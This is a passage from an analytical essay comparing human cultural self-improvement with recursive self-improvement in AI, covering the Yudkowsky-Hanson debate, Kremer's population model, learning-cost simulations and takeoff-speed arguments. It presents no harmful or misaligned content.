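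He also said he was trying to measure the speed of optimisation, not production. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more food. A fixed supply of prey can support about 9% fewer of the new wolves, so a better design produces a smaller population. In human history, better weapons could have a similar effect. He therefore didn't expect an improvement in the process to appear directly in figures for population or output.

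Hanson wasn't satisfied, since Yudkowsky had written that after a change like science "everything proceeds faster from there", which sounds like a claim about visible speed-ups. He asked why we should expect the next such change to cause a speed-up if earlier ones didn't cause those of the past. Yudkowsky replied that he was using his theory only for easy, broad questions, which don't need as close a fit to the data as predicting how fast an economy will double.

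Yudkowsky is right that output is a poor measure of how well people make improvements, but he offered no alternative that is easy to apply to ancient Mesopotamia. Comparing rates of change in artefacts, like those Perreault collected, before and after writing might work better. Without such a measure, Hanson's test counts against the claim that the deepest changes produce the biggest accelerations, but it doesn't show that writing and science did little for the people who used them.

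### Which changes deserve the name?

Hanson also objected to reserving the term "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He argued that many innovations had widened the range of things people could deliberately improve, and that each created new possibilities for improving everything else. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is reinvestable improvement, meaning gains that go into better tools for making still better tools. He also thought people needed to accept that inventing farming differs from rewriting one's own code before they could argue about whether the results would be similar.

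People still define recursive self-improvement both narrowly and broadly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" when discussing AI systems that can completely build their own successors, which excludes everything people did before computers. But *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 2001 and 2007 Yudkowsky defined the term as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve, not just performance. That definition does not require a change to code or brains. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar criterion, that a lasting change must alter how the next improvement comes about.

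*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. Each version of a system has to help build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that achieves more with the same resources. That successor has to do the same, and so on.

| Requirement | Source | Do writing and science meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A system rewrites its own thinking algorithms | Yudkowsky in 2008 | No |
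| An AI completely builds its successor | Anthropic | No |
| An improvement raises the capacity to improve | Yudkowsky's earlier definition | Probably |
| A lasting change alters how the next improvement comes about | *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* | Yes |
| Each version makes further improvement easier for the next | *From Grind to Grasp* | Nobody has measured it |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explicitly counts culture as one of three kinds of recursive self-improvement. The genetic kind changes a system's basic design, the cultural or "memetic" kind adds reusable knowledge and tools, and the cooperative kind divides work among specialists and reinvests the resources this saves. The paper attributes much more of humans' recent gains to culture than to genes, but notes that AIs can change their own designs far more easily than people can change their genes. It also says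 there is no historical precedent that could be used to fit forecasts of recursive self-improvement in AI. This is compatible with counting culture as recursive self-improvement, because human history can be an example of the process without showing how fast it would happen in AI.

The broad usage also doesn't require a single machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a system of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can improve recursively, and reserves the term "autonomous" recursive self-improvement for cases with little human direction. Eric Drexler's *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* says that AI already improves recursively, through thousands of tools that each make some research task easier.

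Choosing a definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't settle how fast anything will grow. One of Yudkowsky's own examples, Eurisko, illustrates this. Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to design fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it could modify its rules, including the ones that did the modifying. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko more recursive than either people or natural selection, but its improvements soon ran out. Human culture, which he considered less recursive, kept accelerating for thousands of years. Hanson had similarly said that a system able to change its own deepest level might lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

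The strength of the loop matters more than whether it is called recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can hold back several strong ones. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops in AI aren't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own, though they appear to be getting stronger.

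Hanson ended by saying that almost anything can look new or familiar depending on the abstractions you choose, so the question was which ones were useful. He preferred those that had already explained other cases. Yudkowsky replied that predicting a self-rewriting AI from human history was like predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Yudkowsky correctly dismissed Cyc, an attempt to build AI from a huge hand-written database of facts. But he also suspected that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a human's, whereas AI progress turned out to depend on enormous computing power. This is reason to doubt how much clever algorithms can do alone, but it doesn't test his claim about culture.

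### Is civilisation the thing that improves?

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible. He considered human intelligence mostly external, stored in books, mathematics, computers and other people. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never have learned to read. He argued that people's ability to design AI depends mainly on their shared tools, which they have long been improving. In his view, better brains would therefore join an existing loop of self-improvement without changing its character.

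Chollet accepts that the self-improvement loop is real, but in the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* he says that self-improving systems don't usually explode, because improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. His main evidence was that progress looked linear. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it in the later period.

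Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) says that civilisation improves itself only if this means "any positive feedback loop whatsoever". It argues that a nuclear weapon also contains a feedback loop, and nobody would conclude that the weapon is safe because other loops are slow. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their experiments ran at normal speed. He guessed that progress would speed up about 50-fold, and inferred that brains must be a serious bottleneck.

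He cited AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, as evidence that a machine can outdo a whole culture. Starting with only the rules, it surpassed in three days what people had learned over many centuries. This is strong evidence against the idea that only a civilisation can accumulate so much skill. But every game of Go has a clear winner, which gives the program exact feedback, and most research doesn't provide that.

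Yudkowsky's chess example is weaker. The world champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently. That may be true within a single game, but cumulative culture works by passing on improvements, and Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed bureaucracy. He also replied that world economic output had grown exponentially on almost any timescale. That refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. But the reply is awkward on the narrower question of problem-solving, because Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2008 that production was a poor guide to optimisation.

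Like Chollet, Magnus Vinding and Tim Tyler treat civilisation as the thing that improves itself. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's example of the chip-maker Intel, whose faster chips let its engineers run better simulations and design faster chips still. That loop never led to runaway growth, and Naam noted that most large technology companies grow more slowly as they get bigger. Vinding concludes that whether intelligence can explode is basically the same question as whether the economy can. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that the combination of people and machines already modifies itself, and that machines will gradually take over the human share.

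In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay quoted by Brain Networks Laboratory (2021), Ted Chiang mentions double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates as tools that helped people invent more powerful ones. He argues that civilisation improves itself recursively, although individuals are no more intelligent than they used to be. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) similarly attribute earlier "intelligence explosions" to new ways of combining minds, not to better brains. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

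Yudkowsky observed that no training in rational thinking can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein, so small differences between brains matter a great deal. *From AGI to ASI* replies, in effect, that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with every relevant earlier book. Both points are right, and together they suggest that brains and culture multiply each other's effects. If so, asking which did more is like asking whether a field's area is due more to its length or its width. The history of culture shows only what happened when culture grew and brains stayed nearly constant, so it can't show what would happen if both grew at once.

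### What each invention changed

How much of the work of improvement an invention changed matters more than whether it was "recursive". That work involves coming up with new ideas, finding out whether they work, and keeping them in a form that others can learn and combine with other ideas.

Writing mainly changed how people keep ideas, though written records also help people test claims against one another. The Vai readers' results on abstract tasks suggest that it did much less for individuals' ability to come up with ideas. Writing easily passes the survey's test because it changed how later improvements came about, but much of the work of making those improvements still depended on unaided thought.

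Numerals changed less of the process, but they are the clearest case of a tool that helped people make its own successor, as when notation from algebra led to decimals. They don't clearly meet the stricter standard in *From Grind to Grasp*, because nobody knows whether each step took less work than the one before, and the gaps of several centuries between steps don't suggest that it did. Numerals were also little help with problems that weren't about quantities.

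Science went further, because it changed how people decide which ideas to keep. A cook who adds wood ash to maize because her mother did may be preventing pellagra, but she can't learn from custom alone which part of the recipe matters. She could learn this from an experiment that compares people who eat maize with and without the ash. People can also test their own methods this way, as psychologists did when they found that an intelligence test can measure different things in different generations. Yudkowsky himself says that metaknowledge such as science changed the rate of progress and could be self-reinforcing. This concedes a lot to Hanson, even though scientists still have to think of their hypotheses with brains they can't redesign.

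Faster progress in the age of science doesn't prove that science made researchers better at improving things, because the number of researchers also grew enormously. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can accelerate even as each new improvement takes more work, if enough people work in parallel and share what they find. The chip industry kept up its pace for decades in roughly this way, with 18 times as many researchers. To separate the two effects, a historian would have to estimate how much a fixed number of researchers could achieve on equally hard problems with the methods of 1600 and with those of 1900.

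## Why did cultural improvement not run away?

In one sense cultural improvement did run away, because the percentage growth rate of the human population kept rising for most of the last 10,000 years. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compared estimates of world population going back a million years.

| Period | Average growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
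| 200,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE | 0.0007% | 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| 1 CE to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Kremer uses population as a rough measure of technology. He assumes, like Thomas Malthus, that when people found a way to produce more food, their numbers rose until food was as scarce as before. More people then came up with more inventions, and an invention takes no more work to make if a million people use it than if ten do. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology, and therefore grows, at twice the percentage rate.

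Mathematically, growth of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the electrical engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended the population curve and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking. That date has now passed, but the population had stopped following the curve decades earlier. Its growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then declined as birth rates fell.

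The oldest figures are very uncertain, but hardly by enough to create a rise this large. Kremer also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, which rising seas separated from one another at the end of the ice age. By 1500 their technology ranked in the same order as their land area, and so presumably their original populations. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, this order would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring. But the five places also had different plants and animals to farm, and the evidence that Tasmania lost complex skills is poor, so other explanations remain possible.

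Cultural improvement was already explosive by the standards of biological evolution. World population grew more than a thousandfold between 10,000 BCE and 1990, whereas brains took about three million years to triple in size. The questions to answer are why the acceleration stopped and why progress wasn't faster before that.

### When technology outran births

According to Kremer, the acceleration ended because better technology no longer led to many more inventors. People can only have and raise children so fast, so technology eventually improved faster than the population could grow, and income per person rose. Richer and better educated parents then had fewer children, partly because their time had become more valuable.

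Kremer estimates that the speed of technological progress is proportional to p^1.2 × A^0.4, where p is population and A is the level of technology. As long as extra food meant extra people, doubling A eventually supported eight times as many people, so p was proportional to A³. Substituting this into the formula makes the speed proportional to A⁴, and with any power above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. If population stops responding to technology, the speed is proportional only to A^0.4, and the percentage rate of progress falls over time unless something else adds inventors.

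The 4 and the 0.4 are rough estimates because they depend on simple assumptions about land, labour and recent growth. The change from above 1 to below 1 matters more than the exact values. For a while, countries can offset falling births by training a larger share of their people as researchers, as the chip industry's growing research effort illustrates, but that share can't exceed 100%.

### A tower that takes all day to climb

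Newcomers also have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, illustrate this with a short story by Dino Buzzati, in which Gustave Eiffel's workers keep building his tower higher. They climb to the top every morning and back down every night. Eventually the climb takes the whole working day, leaving them no time to build.

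Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, simulated this problem. In a typical version, each person has 1,000 units of effort in a lifetime, and knowledge consists of steps that everyone has to learn in order. Copying a step takes 5 units. Trying to invent the next step takes 10, and about half of all attempts fail. People copy everything they can and spend any remaining effort on inventing.

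Ignoring differences between people, the first generation has nobody to copy, so it makes 100 attempts and finds 50 steps. The second generation uses 250 units to learn those steps, which leaves enough for 75 attempts and about 37 new steps. Each generation adds three-quarters as many steps as the one before, so the total approaches 50/(1 − 0.75), or 200 steps. Progress stops there because learning 200 steps takes all 1,000 units and leaves none for new attempts.

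In this simulation, a larger population makes it more likely that somebody will find the best version of each step, but this helps only up to a point. If learners pick the best idea at every step, extra people stop helping once the population reaches about 100. If they copy everything the most successful person knows, the limit is about 1,000, and they also pick up that person's mistakes. Mesoudi suggests that Newton's interest in alchemy could have misled his successors this way. In Henrich's model, extra learners always help a little, because nobody runs out of time.

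Mesoudi also tried letting knowledge reduce the time needed to learn and to invent. Progress was then slow at first, sped up, and levelled off at a much higher point. It levelled off only because he didn't let either time fall below one unit. It is reasonable to assume that learning always takes some time, but the ceiling is still a result of the model's assumptions, not a discovery about culture. The simulation also has a single line of knowledge that everybody must learn from the beginning, so nobody can specialise.

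André and Baumard point out that the workers could get further if they also built a lift. Knowledge can act as a lift by freeing effort for more learning, even when it has nothing to do with learning itself. Better farming, for example, can leave people more time to study. In Mesoudi's example, if each step freed 4 units of effort, the ceiling would rise from 200 steps to 1,000. If each step freed at least the 5 units it took to learn, there would be no ceiling.

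Mathematics education gives some idea of how long it takes to learn what earlier generations discovered. Mesoudi notes that British children learn arithmetic, which is about 4,000 years old, at ages five to seven, algebra at 11 to 14, and calculus, which dates from the 1680s, at 16 to 18. Students don't reach measure theory, which dates from around 1900, until they are at least 22. There is now more to learn, but a teenager can learn in two years what took Newton's generation whole careers, so better teaching has also made learning much faster.

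### Older inventors and bigger teams

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) looked for signs of this problem among inventors. If there is more to learn, inventors should start later, specialise more and depend more on colleagues. He used American patents and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors on a public website.

| Measure | Change |
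|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 |
| Chance that a lone inventor changes field between patents | Down about 6% per decade |

Fields that build on more earlier patents also have larger teams and more specialists. Surprisingly, the average age at first patent is still about 29 in nearly every field, from furniture to nuclear technology. Jones argues that people avoid fields that require much more study for the same reward, so inventors in difficult fields study for about as long as others but learn a narrower subject. That fits the data, but he had to limit the age analysis to people who first patented between 25 and 35, and the inventors whose ages he found were not a random sample. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* cites a review by Matt Clancy that found the overall evidence for a growing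 burden fairly strong, but the patent evidence on age mixed.

The change in age is clearer for the most important discoveries. Mesoudi describes another study by Jones, of 294 Nobel laureates and major inventors, in which the most productive age rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000. Output after 40 declined in the same way in both years, so people lost productive years at the start of their careers. The age at which laureates received their doctorates also rose by four years.

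Larger teams could have other causes, such as cheaper communication, expensive equipment or looser rules about who counts as an author. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate these from the burden of knowledge. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation, so mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had much more to learn. In subfields where Soviet work was strong, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the 20 years before 1990 to 1.78 in the 20 years after, compared with a rise from 1.26 to 1.55 in other subfields. Authors in the subfields with strong Soviet work also became more specialised, and the pattern appeared in Japanese journals too, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan.

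This is strong evidence that new knowledge makes people specialise and work together, but not that it slows progress. The Soviet results gave mathematicians more to learn but also more to build on, and larger teams may have been a good way to use them.

The blog post *against the burden of knowledge* argues that people often don't have to learn the old material. Medieval astronomers spent years mastering the complicated loops Ptolemy used to explain the planets' movements, but after Copernicus put the sun at the centre, their successors could ignore most of this. People can also buy a tool without learning how it works, as software companies do with computers. The post attributes the rising ages and larger teams to academic institutions rewarding established researchers and cautious projects. Bad institutions may well explain some of the trend, but they don't explain why teams grew fastest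 in the subfields that had just received Soviet mathematics.

Physics supports the point about discarding old knowledge. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports that the share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work by the age of 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, as quantum mechanics was replacing older theories, and later declined. So a scientific revolution can relieve the burden for a while, but nobody can plan one.

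### The same brains throughout

The burden of knowledge depends on a limit on learning that culture has barely changed. As Jones points out, people can hand over a machine or a building, but every child is born knowing almost nothing and absorbs information at a limited rate. In Mesoudi's simulation, this limit is the budget of 1,000 units. Doubling the brain's learning speed would double the ceiling, and if the brain kept improving along with the culture, the ceiling might disappear.

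Yudkowsky may be right that unchanging brains set the ultimate limit, but they can't explain why progress was fast in some periods and slow in others. Population growth became more than 50 times faster between early farming and the 1960s, while brains stayed much the same.

Specialisation gets around the limit by spreading knowledge over many brains, but it makes knowledge easier to lose. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated populations of about 800 people who knew roughly 2,500 kinds of tool. In one population everyone could learn every tool, and in the other each of ten guilds had its own tools. When the number of people varied between 600 and 1,000, the stock of tools varied between 2,140 and 2,850 without guilds and between 1,520 and 3,580 with them. The range was wider with guilds because each had so few members to preserve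 its skills. Guilds had the advantage in larger populations, and a guild of 1,000 people was quite stable.

Loss and imperfect copying can therefore keep a small society at a level where it forgets as much as it invents, as also happens in Henrich's model. They are a poor explanation for the slowing of modern science, which has millions of participants and printed records.

### Why faster growth still can't reach infinity

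Generation time also limits how fast a culture can improve. Suppose a culture improves by 10% per round for 300 years. If each round takes 30 years because new pupils have to grow up, there is time for ten rounds, and the culture improves by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If each round takes one year, there is time for 300 rounds, and the factor is 1.1^300, or about 2.6 trillion.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord shows that a minimum round time also makes it impossible to reach infinity in a finite time. If a quantity A starts at 2 and grows continuously at a speed of A², it reaches infinity after half a unit of time. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote.

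Now suppose A grows in rounds of fixed length, and each round adds A². A goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The percentage gain rises every round, so A grows far faster than exponentially. But only a finite number of rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is always finite.

If the first round took 30 years, the second 15, the third 7.5 and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into 60 years. But children can't grow up in a week, so the population would never have become infinite in November 2026, even if parents had kept having large families.

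Generation time limits the speed of growth but not the level it can eventually reach. If each round adds a fixed percentage and can't get any shorter, growth settles into an ordinary exponential curve, which can still reach very high levels.

Human culture also has more than one kind of round. A mathematician can use a colleague's theorem within weeks of reading it, but training another mathematician takes more than 20 years. Printed journals shortened the first kind of round. If Jones is right that people now need more training before they can contribute, the second kind has become longer, whereas growth towards infinity would require it to become shorter.

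### What would tell the brakes apart?

| Brake | Effect | What has loosened it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling birth rates | Slows growth | Schooling, which lets more people do research |
| Learning costs | Caps what one person can master, but only slows a society that specialises | Textbooks, better notation, new theories and ready-made tools |
| Fixed brains | Sets the height of that personal cap | Writing, which reduces how much people have to remember |
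| Loss and copying errors | Caps culture where losses equal gains | Writing and printing |
| Generation time | Limits speed | Printing, for adults who are already trained |

Falling birth rates best explain why the long acceleration ended, because the timing fits. The limits of brains and childhood were there all along, so they better explain why progress was never faster. Schooling has both helped and slowed progress, because it makes each piece of knowledge quicker to learn but also keeps people in training until well into their twenties.

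Growth curves alone can't show whether growth will reach a ceiling. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price observed that the number of scientific papers doubled every 10 to 15 years, but thought this was only the early part of an S-shaped curve. Such a curve looks almost the same as an exponential one until growth begins to slow. Ord similarly argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out explosive growth without strong assumptions about what happens next.

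Changes that affect only one brake would be more informative. If training is the main obstacle, a shorter course that teaches the same material should lead to more discoveries per researcher. It would help much less if the remaining problems are harder. Mesoudi also predicts that inventions that make discovery easier, such as new instruments, will speed up a field sooner than those that make learning easier. Historians could test this by comparing fields that gained a new instrument with fields that gained a good textbook.

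Kremer's theory differs from André and Baumard's over whether population size matters. André and Baumard think it has little effect once knowledge is near its ceiling, and that progress depends on how much time and wealth people can spend on learning and inventing. They therefore expect unrelated fields to flourish and stagnate together. Comparing rich and poor countries won't settle this, because a country can use inventions made elsewhere, as Kremer says of Belgium. A better test would be a long period in which the world's population shrank while people kept getting richer. Kremer's theory would predict slower progress unless wealth made each person much more inventive, which he accepts is possible.

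## Which of the limits on human culture also bind AI?

AI escapes some of the limits on human culture. A child needs about twenty years of growing and learning before she can do research, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as its chips allow, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. Experiments and new chip factories, however, still take time no matter who plans them. People who use the human case to forecast AI progress have drawn conflicting lessons from it.

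### Did humans cross a threshold that AI could cross too?

Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, yet only humans write books and build cities. The cultural explanation is that our ancestors became good enough at learning from one another for knowledge to accumulate, which then favoured larger brains and still better learning. If a fairly small change started this feedback loop, AI systems might also improve gradually until they reach a similar threshold, and then improve abruptly.

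Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so they start with a large share of the culture that humans took thousands of years to accumulate. That weakens the argument, which assumes that AI still has this threshold to cross. A further jump would need a new cause, such as AI systems accumulating knowledge among themselves faster than people can.

A related argument is that training might create a faster learning process inside an AI, just as evolution slowly built human brains that then learned far faster than evolution could. Quintin Pope rejects this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* replies that the traits of modern humans don't reveal what set off the human takeoff. Children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but this may be a result of living with culture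 for so long. Similarly, the loyalty and harmlessness of chihuahuas don't show that their wolf ancestors were unusually loyal or harmless. If this objection is right, it weakens any forecast that relies on a particular cause of the human takeoff, whether the forecast is for a jump or for steady progress.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to advance without a sudden jump, because somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first. He thinks human evolution is weak evidence against this. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not the ability to accumulate culture, and a trait can change abruptly when it isn't being selected for. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily. Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff" only by comparison, since he expects the slightly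 worse systems to transform the world almost as fast as the more powerful ones would.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* tests this argument by asking whether some simple change to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture. If so, it matters a lot whether AI developers could overlook a similarly simple improvement for years. They have strong reasons to look for one because they want more useful products, but they might not find the change that would help most.

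AI also doesn't have to develop the way humans did. In the cultural brain simulation, copying others is valuable partly because large brains are dangerous and everyone dies. The cost of running an AI model grows roughly in proportion to its size, and a model doesn't age, so one system could hold knowledge that people have to divide among many specialists.

### Can AI get tested knowledge faster than people did?

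*Limits to Learning* draws the opposite lesson from human history, that intelligence depends on knowledge people gained slowly by trial and error. Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit knew how to build igloos and hunt. Even the engineers behind the moon landings needed a budget that let them fail at building rockets until they had enough data. The essay illustrates the point with a choice between having every research paper of the next fifty years today and having an IQ of 200. It argues that AI faces the same constraint, because a larger model can get more out of its data but can't make up for data it lacks.

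The essay treats AlphaGo Zero as a special case because self-play gave it virtually unlimited data about Go, while nobody can generate unlimited data about the physical world.

AI need not advance at the human pace, even though thinking can't replace observation. Much of the delay in human history came from losing discoveries, or from waiting for them to reach someone who could use them. A thousand copies of a model could each try a different method and pool their results the same day. Other fields also differ from Go to varying degrees in how quickly they give feedback. A computer can check a program or a proof in seconds, but patients in a drug trial may need months to respond. AI research lies in between, because testing a new training method may take anything from a few minutes on a small model to a long run on a large one.

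In a 2025 interview with Henrich, *Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for a jump. He suggested that if progress depends on how many minds are in contact, a huge population of AIs that could copy everything they know would make humans look like isolated Tasmanians. Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, but said he had no strong opinions about how far this would go.

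Henrich worried that AI might lose some of the accidents that help people innovate. Many innovations began as copying mistakes. Chance meetings matter too, and he pointed to research in which Silicon Valley companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, bad weather and pandemics also force people to try new things. He wondered how a very uniform system would make up for the lack of such events, and what would happen when developers run out of training data.

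In Henrich's model of crafts, skill can't rise unless learners vary. If an AI is copied perfectly and every copy behaves identically, both α (the typical learner's shortfall) and β (the scatter among learners) are zero, so skill neither falls nor rises, even with a million copies. If copying is perfect but the copies still try different things, a million of them gain 14.4β per round. A million people learning a craft with α at 7β would gain about half as much.

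Developers can create this variety on purpose, for instance by giving copies different instructions or training several different models. Patel imagined copying an exceptionally good company a thousand times, including how its board makes decisions. Henrich answered that an exact copy might no longer suit the world ten years later, but accepted that many different versions could solve the problem.

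### A new kind of library?

Some researchers think that comparing AI with a population of learners is a mistake. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries are. They also compare it to a market price, which condenses a lot of knowledge about an economy into one usable number but loses detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind.

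This would put large models in the same group as numerals and printing. The models could greatly improve what people can do, but people would still have to make the discoveries. As Farrell and colleagues put it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They accepted that artificial systems might one day investigate the world for themselves, but wrote in 2025 that existing ones were very far from matching the human ability to do so.

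That is a good description of a model that only answers questions from its training data. It fits less well when developers let the model write code, run experiments and change its approach based on the results, as AI companies now do. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But a system doesn't need motives of its own to add to culture. Homing pigeons, for example, improve one another's routes without meaning to.

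Farrell and colleagues share Henrich's worry about uniformity. Large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about new ones, so heavy use of them could make culture more uniform. To counter this, Farrell and colleagues suggest letting models with different perspectives debate one another. Uniformity could also reinforce itself. According to *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), AI may increasingly mediate every stage of cultural evolution, including how people create, pass on and select ideas.

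### The human brakes, one by one

| Brake on human culture | What is different for AI | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Falling birth rates | Companies can copy a model | Every copy needs chips and electricity |
| Learning costs | One training run serves every copy | Somebody has to update the model |
| Fixed brains | Developers can change weights, design and training methods | They can't predict the effect of most changes |
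| Loss and copying errors | Copies are exact | Fewer lucky mistakes |
| Generation time | A new copy needs no childhood | Experiments, training runs and chip production take time |

The time and effort spent on learning probably change the most. If a mathematician needs 20 years of education, a thousand mathematicians need 20,000 years, and the next thousand need as much again, whereas a thousand copies of a model need only one training run. In Mesoudi's simulation, progress stopped because each person used up a lifetime's effort relearning old steps, and copying a model removes that repetition. The model must still be trained the first time, and it usually stops learning when training ends, so later discoveries reach it only through further training or in the material users give it.

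Copying also removes most of the delay caused by generational turnover. A company can replace an old model with a new one for all its users in a day, whereas arithmetic teachers kept training pupils in the old methods for centuries. The people who use the model still have to change their habits.

Developers can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, in a way that no one can change a brain. In Yudkowsky's terms, this removes much of the protected level. But developers don't understand what most individual weights do, so they usually change them by further training and then test the result. This is closer to breeding or teaching than to rewriting a program line by line. Unlike teachers, though, developers can keep a successful change and give it to every later copy of the model.

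Generation time is the limit most likely to remain. Suppose one round of research takes ten days, four for a training run and six for writing code and studying the results. If agents did the six days of work instantly, the round would take four days and research would be two and a half times as fast. Going faster would require shorter training runs or more informative small experiments. If the next improvement needed a new chip factory, the round would take years. Forethought's result that growth can't approach infinity unless generation time shrinks towards zero applies here too.

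### Do diminishing returns stop AI too?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these remaining limits make an intelligence explosion unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Thorstad accepts that AIs can handle large bodies of knowledge better than people can, which would remove one cause of the decline. But he thinks the main cause is that the remaining problems are harder, which would still be true if AIs did the research.

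He also expects bottlenecks. Better AI hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and nobody could make all of this work thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware is also approaching physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration, however. Forethought works through a model that includes them. The speed of improvement is proportional to

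L^s × A^(1−d)

where L is the amount of research labour and A is how efficiently AI uses computing power. The exponent s shows how well extra researchers' work adds up (below 1 if they duplicate one another), and d shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. With human researchers, L doesn't depend on A. When AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the labour, so L is proportional to A and the speed becomes proportional to

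A^(1+s−d)

If s is 0.7 and d is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2, and the percentage rate of growth keeps rising even though each idea is harder to find than the last. If d is 0.9, the exponent is 0.8 and the percentage rate falls. The rate therefore rises only if AI labour grows faster than the problems get harder. The model doesn't establish whether it will, and it leaves out some of Thorstad's bottlenecks. It also assumes that AI already does research as well as a person, and it measures efficiency, not intelligence.

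Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad could fairly reply that nobody has a unit of intelligence, so his opponents can't show that it grows exponentially either.

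He is also arguing against a very strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to make research several times faster for some years.

### How much research AI agents did in 2026

The best recent evidence shows that AI agents can do a lot of research work, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

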